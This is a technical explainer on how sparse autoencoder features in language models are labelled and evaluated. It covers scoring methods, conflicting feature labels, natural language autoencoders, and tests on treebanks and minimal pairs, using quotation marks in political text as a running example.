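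The choice of passages given to the labelling model can change the label. For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a label about buffers (things that separate or protect). Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature's activity better. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a clear label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored little better than chance. Nearly every passage contains function words, so a label that mentions only these may mean that the labelling model found no pattern.

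A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it covers every case in which the feature is active (high recall) but also many in which it isn't (low precision). The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses the cases after "won't".

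### Scoring by correlation

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A model reads a label and a new passage, and predicts the strength of the neuron or feature at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths s and the actual strengths a:

r = cov(s, a) / (σ_s · σ_a)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a prediction unrelated to the truth gives about 0.

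For example, suppose a 20-token passage contains six words enclosed in two quotation marks. A feature has strength 1 at the closing mark and 0 everywhere else, and the simulating model predicts 1 wherever the label applies.

| Label | Tokens it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation marks | 1 | 1.00 |
| Quotation marks | 2 | 0.69 |
| Phrases enclosed by quotation marks, with the marks | 8 | 0.28 |

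The last label resembles a Neuronpedia label for feature 19425, which is active on closing marks. Simulation scoring penalises it heavily because it predicts activity at seven tokens where there is none.

The choice of test passages also affects the score. Bills and colleagues combined passages with the strongest activations and random passages. Most features are off in nearly all random text, so this score mainly measures whether a label distinguishes a feature's strongest activations from zero. To test weaker activations too, Bricken and colleagues drew half of their examples from across each feature's range of strengths. For each feature in their one-layer model, Anthropic's Claude predicted strengths in 60 examples of nine tokens, or 540 predictions. They compared the predicted and actual strengths using Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, and found that Claude predicted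 the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

They also tested the labels on output tokens. Claude received a label and a token it had not seen before, and judged whether the feature should make that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were among those the feature promoted most, and the other half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the labels came only from passages that activated the features, this is some evidence that the tokens a feature promotes are often related to the text that activates it. The result may not fully hold for models with more layers.

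A human comparison also found features easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the scoring model has to make a prediction at every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests in which the model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model is given a label and five passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with Llama 3.1 70B, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features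 and fuzzing $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

A label can score well on one test and badly on another. In Gemma 2 9B, the label for one feature begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. In fuzzing, the scorer correctly accepted "is" when it was marked in a sentence such as "this is technically correct syntax". In detection, where no words are marked, it failed to identify which of the many sentences with such verbs would activate the feature. In both active examples given by Paulo and colleagues, "is" follows "this", while in one of the sentences the scorer wrongly accepted, it follows "road". The feature may therefore respond to a specific construction that the label doesn't describe, although two examples are not enough to establish this.

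Another feature in the same layer had the label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", which scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise marked text as a link, but it could not predict which parts of the link would activate the feature. Syntactic labels have the same problem when they name a construction without identifying which word in it activates the feature.

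Some labels score well on both tests. One feature, active in a sentence that begins with a quotation, had the label "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue" and scores of 0.90 and 0.82. The model can use an opening quotation mark just before a pronoun to detect that a quotation has begun, so this is a plausible token-in-context feature.

### Why good scores say little about politics

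In both tests, a label can score well without describing the context, because random passages that lack the feature's token are easy to reject. This matters especially for token-in-context features. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random non-activating passages can't show whether a feature is active on a token in general or only in a specific context.

The choice of non-activating passages can have a large effect on a label's score. Suppose a feature is active on quotation marks only in political text, and one random passage in ten contains a quotation mark. On a detection test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages, the incomplete label "quotation marks" correctly classifies all 100 activating passages and about 90 of the others, for an accuracy of about 95%. The full label, "quotation marks in political text", can score only about five percentage points higher.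 If every non-activating passage instead contained a quotation mark in non-political text, the incomplete label's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the full label could still reach 100%.

Paulo and colleagues suggest finding harder examples by using features with similar directions. For a suspected political quotation feature, that might mean testing its label on passages that activate other quotation features. A high score on an ordinary detection test gives almost no support to the political part of the label, and it doesn't show whether features of an untrained model would score as well.

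### A label for the passage rather than the token

Labels for English-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B can describe the general style of a passage without identifying the words on which the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives one such feature a label that mentions "conversational and narrative fragments" and lists idioms, filler words, discourse markers, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions, hesitations and question-and-answer formats. One example for this feature is a transcript of casual speech full of "yeah" and "uh".

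The label has an F1 score of 0.725 on detection and 0.469 on fuzzing. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The gap suggests that the label helps a scorer recognise the right kind of passage but not the active tokens, as expected for a list that covers so much of ordinary English. The detection score is also less impressive than it looks. If half of the test examples activate the feature, a scorer that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667.

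The selection criteria for these features also cast doubt on the word "conversational". To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature that common in English would be active in formal text too, so the label may describe only the passages that the labelling model was given. This label is not typical, as the median accuracy across all the language-specific features was 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

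### How far to trust a score

High scores do not guarantee accurate labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels of Bills and colleagues, treating each as a claim about which texts activate the neuron. Among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had scored as well explained, precision was only 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the activations the labels predicted did not occur. Interventions gave little or no evidence that these neurons caused the model to behave as the labels implied.

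Scores for individual features are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models repeatedly while changing the text collection, the random choice of passages, the labelling model, or the wording of the label. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

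ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 counts as poor. When only the random choice of passages changed, detection scores had an ICC of 0.18 in Pythia-160M and 0.07 in Apertus-8B, and simulation scores had an ICC slightly below zero in both. Except on fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features under one random choice overlapped with the ten highest under another about as much as chance would predict.

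When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the labels, fuzzing scores were much less consistent than detection scores, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.24 and 0.27 compared with 0.82 and 0.93. But in an earlier study, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate labels for 81 features, and fuzzing had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, ahead of simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Fuzzing may track human judgement on average but depend too much on wording to be reliable for a single feature.

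Average scores were much steadier. The mean detection score in Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. These scores are therefore safer for describing a large set of features than for deciding whether one feature responds to quotations or to politics.

### Conflicting labels on Neuronpedia

Using the same labelling method, two models gave different labels to feature 3-res-jb/6250 of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "quotes or reported speech", while GPT-4o mini labelled it "phrases related to political leadership and actions". The feature's output weights support the political label. Eight of the ten tokens it promotes most are forms of "political", "partisan", "ideologically" or "democracy", and none concerns speech or quotation. Output weights are only a rough guide this early in a model, but a list this consistent is unlikely to be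 an accident.

The feature's density is 2.662%, 27 times that of feature 19425, so it is very unlikely to respond only to quotation marks in political text. It could be active on many words in political passages, on words inside quotations, or on both. At that density, the feature was active on roughly 84,000 tokens of the text used for the record, and each labelling model can have received only a tiny fraction of them.

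Stored copies of the record contain no activating passages, so it isn't possible to check what the models saw. One plausible explanation is that the feature responds to political text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo received passages from news articles in which politicians were speaking. Every passage could then fit both labels. A few sentences that separate speech from politics would help:

| Sentence | Reported speech | Politics | Both required |
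|---|---|---|---|
| "Taxes will fall," the senator said. | On | On | On |
| "Dinner is ready," the cook said. | On | Off | Off |
| The senator voted against the bill. | Off | On | Off |
| The cook chopped the onions. | Off | Off | Off |

The last three columns give the predictions of three hypotheses. Combining the two labels into "reported speech in political text" gives a separate hypothesis, which neither labelling model produced. A feature for political text is more likely on the available evidence.

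Labels can also conflict in how specific they are. Feature 16195 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B has three labels on Neuronpedia: "punctuation marks and their usage in sentences", "Appears before UUIDs or JSON formatting" and "closing punctuation and quotes". (A UUID is a long identifier used in software, and JSON is a format for storing data.) Eight of the ten tokens with the highest output weights contain a double quotation mark, usually followed by a comma, as in `",` and `]",`.

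These weights fit the label about closing quotes best, but they describe the next token, so the feature may be active just before a quotation closes and not on the closing mark itself. The label about JSON makes some sense, because JSON puts text between double quotation marks and often has a comma straight after. The first label is the least useful, since a feature with a density of 0.089% can't be responding to punctuation in general.

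In layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, feature 4375 has only one label on Neuronpedia, "punctuation marks and formatting elements in the text". The feature's density is 0.012%, about one token in 8,300, so this label is also far too broad. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most are forms of "quote", "quoted" or "quotation", and the tenth is "attrib", perhaps the start of "attribution". The weights are at most 0.09, as small as those of feature 22001, but they are more informative because the tokens are so consistent. The feature might be active on punctuation near words about quoting, in which case the label describes the active token but leaves out its context.

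### Near-identical labels in large collections

Labels become even harder to use when many features share one. For *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, GPT-5 mini labelled 36,864 features from a late layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 strongest passages for each. Of the 17 punctuation features in the published list, four have nearly the same label:

| Feature | Label, shortened |
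|---|---|
| 3618 | The sentence-final full stop |
| 13631 | Sentence-final periods |
| 4451 | Sentence-final periods |
| 15331 | Sentence-final punctuation, the period or full stop |

These features could result from feature splitting, with each one active on full stops in a different kind of text. The labelling prompt contained only passages that activated one feature, so the model could not find such a difference by comparing them with passages for the other full-stop features. The label for feature 27755 is more specific and mentions full stops before phrases such as "This is because" and "In addition". If that label is accurate, the feature must reflect a prediction of the next words, because those phrases come after the full stop.

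The prompt also seems to have created a category of labels, called "Markers". It put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and most of the 21 labels in this group describe those brackets. Feature 16758, for example, is labelled as responding to a word's formatting and not its meaning. The labelling model almost certainly treated the prompt's notation as part of the text. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by telling their labelling model not to mention the marks.

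Such errors matter when people use labels to select features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) represent a document by the maximum strength of each feature in it, then keep only the features whose labels match a topic or style of interest. To group solutions to maths problems by reasoning style, they kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". This should filter out most features for punctuation and grammar, which might otherwise cause the solutions to be grouped by formatting.

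The filter doesn't remove everything related to discourse structure. Solutions in one of the resulting groups used transitions like "First" and "Then", while those in another used connectives like "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings, which represent each document as a vector without labelled dimensions, grouped the same solutions by subject, such as time or money. But the filter depends on the quality of the labels. For example, a search for features about quotation would probably miss one with a label like that of feature 4375.

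When Jiang and colleagues relabel a feature, they give the model ten activating and ten non-activating samples and instruct it to consider the text before the active tokens. The non-activating samples should help with labels that are too broad, but if they are random, they won't separate one full-stop feature from another.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

A label can predict perfectly where a feature is active and still leave the feature's role unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences, and the passages where it is active aren't enough to tell which.

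*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of labelling features by their effects on the model's output. VocabProj gives a labelling model the tokens with the highest and lowest output weights. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the labelling model the tokens whose scores change most. TokenChange takes more computation but includes the effects of later layers.

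Two tests scored the labels, one on the feature's inputs and one on its outputs. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher mean activation. For the output test, the model was steered with the feature and, separately, with two random features, and another model had to pick which of the three resulting texts matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, labels from activating passages succeeded 49.2% of the time on the output test, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Labels from passages usually did better on the input test. For Gemma-2, combining methods improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

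Some features make sense only when we know both what text activates them and what words they promote. One was active in sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war, which suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Similarly, a quotation feature could be active on a speaker's name and promote an opening quotation mark, and a label based on only one of these would miss the connection.

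Paulo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a score for interventions. A feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A feature with a poor label may therefore still have a clear role, but one that is easier to describe by the feature's effects than by the passages that activate it.

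### Describing an activation without a dictionary

Natural language autoencoders, a newer method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues proposed in 2026, produce a description directly from an activation. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). In the recipe that *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) follows for the open model Qwen3-8B, the verbalizer receives a higher reward when the reconstruction has a smaller squared error.

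A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation at one token, which avoids the need to label features one at a time. However, its description can mention both politics and an open quotation without showing whether the model represents them in one direction or two. The description may also omit grammar, because leaving out a property that accounts for little of the activation adds little to the squared error. The initial training could make this omission more likely. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbalizer first learns from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and summaries tend to be about content.

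Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is correct, because a description could identify an activation through a few distinctive details and be wrong about the rest. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were better at determining their properties. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the cycle of description and reconstruction worked.

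The verbalizer might also guess the nearby text from the activation and describe that text, a problem known as text inversion. A correct mention of a quotation would then show only that the preceding words could be recovered from the activation, not that the model represented being inside a quotation. There is some evidence that verbalizers can do more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although none of the prompts contained it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) added and subtracted activations, as in an analogy, so that the result did not correspond to any actual passage. The descriptions mostly named the expected answer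 and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

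## Tests on grammatically annotated text and matched sentences

A feature's label is based on passages where the feature is active, so it can miss what happens elsewhere. Annotated text avoids this problem. In a treebank, linguists have marked each word's part of speech and the word it depends on, so researchers can check a feature at every plural noun, including those where the feature is off. Researchers can also run this kind of check on a smaller scale with matched sentences, by comparing the feature's strength in two sentences that differ in one property.

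### Precision, recall and AUC

Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 500 plural nouns, and a feature is active on 300 of them and on 95 other tokens. As a detector of plural nouns, the feature has a precision of 300/395, or 76%, and a recall of 300/500, or 60%.

Precision depends on how common the property is. If the sample had only 100 plural nouns and the feature were active at the same rates, it would respond to 60 plural nouns and 99 other tokens, and its precision would fall to 38%.

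The AUC (area under the ROC curve) doesn't depend on how common the property is. It is the probability that a feature is stronger at a random token with the property than at a random token without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If we record only whether the feature is on or off, the AUC becomes

AUC = (1 + r − f) / 2

where r is the share of tokens with the property on which the feature is active, and f is the share of all other tokens on which it is active. With r = 0.60 and f = 0.01, the AUC is about 0.80 in both samples. A high AUC therefore gives no warning that, when plural nouns are rare, most of the feature's active tokens are something else.

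### A 2×2 test for quotation marks in political text

To test whether a feature responds to quotation marks in political text, we need to annotate whether each token is a closing quotation mark and whether the text is political. In an invented example, a corpus has 100,000 tokens, of which 40% are in political text. It has 1,000 closing quotation marks, and 400 of those are in political text.

In a corpus with 400 closing marks in political text and 600 elsewhere, a feature that is active on half of all closing marks, whatever the topic, is active on 200 political marks and 300 others. Political text then makes up 40% of its examples, the same as its share of the marks in the corpus. A feature that is active on 50% of the political marks and 5% of the others is active on 200 and 30, so 87% of its examples are political.

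Even a rate of 87% doesn't establish that the feature combines the two properties. The feature may be active throughout political text, regardless of quotation. To rule this out, we also need its rates on tokens that aren't quotation marks.

| Feature responds to | Mark, political | Mark, other text | Other token, political | Other token, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
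| Political text | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Quotation marks in political text | 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last two features have the same rates on quotation marks and differ only on other tokens. We can reduce the four rates to one number, the interaction:

I = (mark, political − mark, other text) − (other token, political − other token, other text)

The interaction measures how much more the topic matters at a quotation mark than at other tokens. It is 45 percentage points for the joint feature and zero for the other two.

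The number of tokens in each cell also matters. The corpus has 39,600 political tokens that aren't closing quotation marks. If the joint feature were active on 1% of them, those 396 tokens would outnumber the 230 quotation marks on which it is active. Most of its examples would then be tokens other than closing quotation marks, even though it would be active on those tokens at a rate 50 times lower than on political quotation marks.

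Even a large interaction can have another cause. Feature 19425 of GPT-2 small tends to activate more strongly after longer quotations. If politicians' quotations were longer than other people's, a similar feature could seem to respond more strongly to politics. A fair test would compare activations on the same kind of quotation mark after quotations of similar length, preferably from the same publications.

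### When grammatical forms and topics go together

Some sentence forms are much more common in text on one subject than on another, and language models can learn to rely on this connection. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this using syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. They further trained the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in. Each kind of fact had its own template, with wording that gave no hint of the subject, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y".

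They then asked for the same facts using either the usual template or one for another kind of fact. In another test, they kept the usual template but replaced key words with their antonyms.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual template | Another subject's template | Usual template with antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

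Accuracy fell by roughly half when the template came from another subject, but hardly changed when the wording had the opposite meaning. Still, the usual template was not enough on its own. Accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.24 when Shaib and colleagues filled it with random words of the right parts of speech.

This experiment shows that models can learn such a connection when it holds without exception in the training data. It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary training. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of tweets using reworded prompts, its accuracy fell from 0.85 with templates that counted as familiar to 0.48 with others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36, but Shaib and colleagues call that result speculative because they could not confirm that GPT-4o's training data included the task.

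The way they sorted the templates is also a problem. A template counted as familiar for a given input if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Templates that confused the model for any other reason would therefore have counted as unfamiliar, so some of the drop would have occurred regardless of familiarity.

Shaib and colleagues measured models' answers and didn't look for features. Still, their results make joint features of form and topic more plausible, since a direction representing both together would help a model that relies on the connection between them. The results also show why a test needs examples that break the usual pairing, such as political text without quotations and quotations about cooking.

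### Parts of speech

Part of speech is convenient for testing features because treebanks mark it on every word. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) asked whether categories such as "noun" and "determiner" correspond to single features. They used Llama-3-8B and a dictionary of 131,072 features that EleutherAI had trained on its activations, mainly at layer 30, near the output. Their annotated text was the GUM treebank, which has 252,284 tokens of English from academic writing, news, blogs, legal texts and other genres, each labeled with one of 17 part-of-speech tags.

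For each tag, they trained a probe to distinguish tokens with that tag from all others, using the strengths of the features as input. The probes did well on most tags. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and counted how many of the top ones they needed for at least one to be active on 95% of the tokens with that tag.

Every tag needed more than one feature. The published percentages imply about 4 features for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 7 for punctuation, 11 for determiners, 34 for nouns, 52 for verbs and 81 for adjectives. The groups for all 17 tags contained 498 different features, 12% of which served more than one tag. A classifier that used only these features chose the right tag for 87% of tokens, about as well as one that used the whole dictionary. Accuracy fell to 69% when Bondielli and colleagues replaced half of the 498 with random features, and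 to 24% when they replaced all of them.

The 95% requirement concerns recall only, and a feature that was active on every token would meet it for all 17 tags. On new text, the groups kept their high recall but were not very specific. Bondielli and colleagues measured this with a distinctiveness score:

D = (rate at which the tag's own group is active) / (sum of the rates for all 17 groups)

Both rates are for tokens with the tag in question, and a group counts as active if at least one of its features is. A score of 1 would mean that only the right group was ever active, and 0.06 would mean that all the groups were equally active. The average was 0.27. Since the right group was active about 95% of the time, a typical token must have activated the groups for three or four tags at once, and a typical interjection about ten.

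Precision was even lower in short constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", averaging only 19%, while recall averaged 94%. This was partly because some features are active on the first token of any text. In one example, adding "1." to the start of a sentence moved the activation of these features from "I" to "1".

Several features for individual words can also look like one feature for a category. English has few determiners, so a feature for "the", another for "a" and several more could cover nearly all of them without any feature that represents determiners in general. Bondielli and colleagues accept this explanation for the small groups but argue that memorising words plays only a minor role overall. When they assigned each word a random tag and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real tags.

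This result is less convincing because their classifier trained on the model's embeddings also reached 88%, the same as the one trained on features from layer 30. Embeddings are the vectors before the first layer, and they depend only on the token itself. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone is usually enough to guess the tag. The raw activations at layer 30 gave 92%, which suggests that context helps, but the features did not preserve that advantage. Words that can have two parts of speech, like "drink", would be a harder test. Bondielli and colleagues mention such words as one reason the groups for nouns and verbs overlap.

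In this dictionary, a part of speech is spread across many features, some of which probably respond to particular words. The exact number should not be taken too literally because it depends on the 95% threshold and the tags. For example, "noun" combines singular and plural nouns, and a dictionary could still have a single feature for a narrower property.

### Features that are active on a large share of tokens

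A single feature for all nouns would need a density of about 17% in the GUM treebank, far above Bloom's warning level of 1%.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined dense features in Gemma 2 2B, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these features were a by-product of training the dictionary, they removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the same number of directions belonging to less active features, dense features appeared again. The original dense features therefore reflected something in the model's activations.

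Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents a single line. In layer 2, for instance, one feature in a pair is active on words that carry a lot of meaning, and the other is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, an annotated collection of American English, to test how well a word's part of speech predicts whether a feature is on. This is the reverse of the usual detection test. Single categories such as verbs did not predict the features well. The best predictor was a broad category they called "meaningful words", which combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It predicted many dense features in the early layers with an AUC of about 0.8.

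An AUC of 0.8 is respectable but leaves many exceptions. Because the category and the feature are both yes-or-no values here, the AUC is the average of the share of active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of inactive tokens that aren't. For example, shares of 85% and 75% would give an AUC of 0.8, with 15% of the active tokens outside the category.

The features a dictionary learns can be narrower or broader than grammatical categories. Bondielli and colleagues found dozens of features for adjectives alone, while the dense features in Gemma group adjectives with nouns and verbs.

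### Dependency relations and structural probes

Parts of speech belong to individual words, but much of syntax concerns relations between words. In a dependency tree, each word except the main one is linked to its head, the word it depends on. In the sentence "The critics of the bill were wrong", the main word is "wrong". "Critics" links directly to it, although the two are five words apart. "Bill" and "were" are next to each other in the sentence, but the path between them in the tree has four links, through "of", "critics" and "wrong".

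In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced structural probes, which try to recover such trees from a model's activations. As Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, the probe is a matrix B that maps activations to a smaller space, here with 64 dimensions. Training adjusts B so that, for every pair of words in a sentence,

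‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations at the two words. An algorithm then connects all the words of a sentence with the shortest total length of links, and the result is the predicted tree. The usual score is the share of correct links.

Vigneaux and colleagues calculated this share separately for 42 dependency relations in articles from the Wall Street Journal. They tested five models, including GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. The results varied widely. The probes did best on fixed multiword expressions and the auxiliary verb in passives, and worst on relations between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Rarity does not explain this, because adverbial clauses such as "because I forgot them in the oven" are about as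 common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries.

Two properties of a relation explained much more. One was the distance between the two words in the sentence, and the other was how varied the heads were. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety with a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between two words, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (effectively the same word). Suppose a relation has two heads, each used half the time. H is 1 if their similarity is 0, about 0.42 if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 1. Together with the average distance and its spread, this measure accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT. The probes recovered a relation less well when its heads were more diverse.

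An abstract representation of "subject" or "object" should not depend so much on the particular words. Vigneaux and colleagues take the result as a sign of limited abstraction, and it fits the evidence that many part-of-speech features respond to particular words. But a probe with only 64 dimensions may also perform poorly on diverse heads, so some of the limitation could come from the probe rather than the model.

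A structural probe can find information that no single feature shows. A feature's strength at "critics" can mark that word as a subject, but it cannot by itself identify "wrong" as the word that "critics" is the subject of. The probe compares the activations at two tokens and can combine small contributions from many directions, including those of different features. If a model represents a relation through the relative positions of two vectors, a search for one feature per relation could miss it.

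The probe also has the opposite weakness. Because it is trained on the correct trees, it may pick out information the model doesn't use to make predictions. Vigneaux and colleagues say nobody has yet proved that the models use what the probe finds. Testing this requires interventions like those on grammatical number.

### Minimal pairs

Natural text mixes grammar with vocabulary and topic, and minimal pairs are meant to separate them. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to look for features in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B that correspond to 145 linguistic properties, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The properties range from the past tense and the passive to politeness and metaphor, and each has 50 sentences that contain it and 50 edited versions that don't.

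For each feature, they first computed the average difference in strength:

average difference = (1/N) · Σ [a(s⁺) − a(s⁻)]

where N is the number of pairs, and a(s⁺) and a(s⁻) are the feature's strengths in the sentences with and without the property. They kept the quarter of features with the largest differences in either direction. They then classed each feature as on or off in each sentence and calculated two probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that the feature is on with the property, given that it is off without it. Necessity is the probability that the feature is off without the property, given that it is on with it. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two.

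The following invented results for 50 pairs show how this works.

| With the property | Without the property | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 35 |
| On | On | 5 |
| Off | Off | 8 |
| Off | On | 2 |

Sufficiency is 35/43, or 0.81, and necessity is 35/40, or 0.88, for a score of 0.84. The last row affects neither probability. If 40 pairs were in that row and the other 10 in the top row, both probabilities would be 1, even though adding the property would usually turn the feature off. The average difference would probably be negative then, but the filter doesn't depend on its sign. Jing and colleagues also used GPT-4o to inspect the ten highest-scoring features for each property, which should catch some such mistakes.

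The features selected for English syntax scored an average of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for morphology (the forms of words) and 0.79 for pragmatics. These averages are probably too high, because the same sentences were used to choose and score the features. Among tens of thousands of features, some will also fit 50 pairs by chance. Scores on new pairs would be more informative.

Editing a sentence to change one property can also change others. One example contrasts "I like these books" with the ungrammatical "I like these book", so a feature could respond to the error rather than to the number of the noun. Another removes the simile from "Her eyes shine like stars", which also removes the word "stars". *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges the same risk in existing collections of sentence pairs.

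For quotation marks in political text, a single pair would not be enough. We would need sets of four sentences, which combine minimal pairs with the 2×2 test:

| | Political text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| With quotation marks | The senator called the bill "absurd" on Monday. | The critic called the film "absurd" on Monday. |
| Without | The senator called the bill absurd on Monday. | The critic called the film absurd on Monday. |

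Within each column, a feature must have the same strength in both sentences before the opening mark, because the model hasn't yet reached the difference. The sentences without quotation marks have no token to compare with the closing mark. Using round brackets in those sentences would provide one, and would also show whether the feature responds to any closing punctuation. With many such sets, the average interaction would show whether the effect of quotation marks depends on politics.

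### Changes from early to late layers

Several of these studies also followed grammatical information through the layers. Jing and colleagues ran 50 English sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and listed the ten most prominent properties in each layer. They divided the results into four stages:

| Layers | Main properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Word forms and basic syntax | Past tense, plural nouns, passive |
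| 3–8 | Complex syntax | Relative clauses, coordination |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Discourse markers, tag questions, turn-taking |
| 17–31 | Meaning and rhetoric | Metaphor, personification, topic and comment |

This roughly matches the order reported for English-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B, where punctuation came before clauses and discourse came last. But the stages overlap. Metaphor is listed for both layers 3–8 and the last stage, and politeness is listed for the last two stages. The method also ranks properties by prominence, so a property can drop off the list while the model still represents it.

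Parts of speech seem to be an example of this. Bondielli and colleagues could identify them about equally well in layers 2, 15 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, using 530, 501 and 498 features, but the number of features needed for each tag changed. Across those layers, it fell from 71 to 35 to 16 for prepositions and similar words, and rose from 22 to 47 to 60 for proper nouns. The groups were also less distinctive in layer 2, where their average score was 0.15, than in the later layers.

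Dense features change more noticeably across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found most of the features for meaningful words in layers 0 to 4. They also found that features tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10. They identified these features by looking for directions whose strength correlated with the distance from the last full stop or line break. Adding artificial line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, which suggests that these features follow the actual structure of the text and not just its formatting.

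In the middle layers, some dense features stay active through long stretches of text about one idea, and the idea differs from passage to passage. In the last layers, many dense features relate to the output, including some that promote or suppress next tokens beginning with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues describe this as a shift from structure to meaning and then to output, but they explained fewer than half of the dense features, and the rest could change that description.

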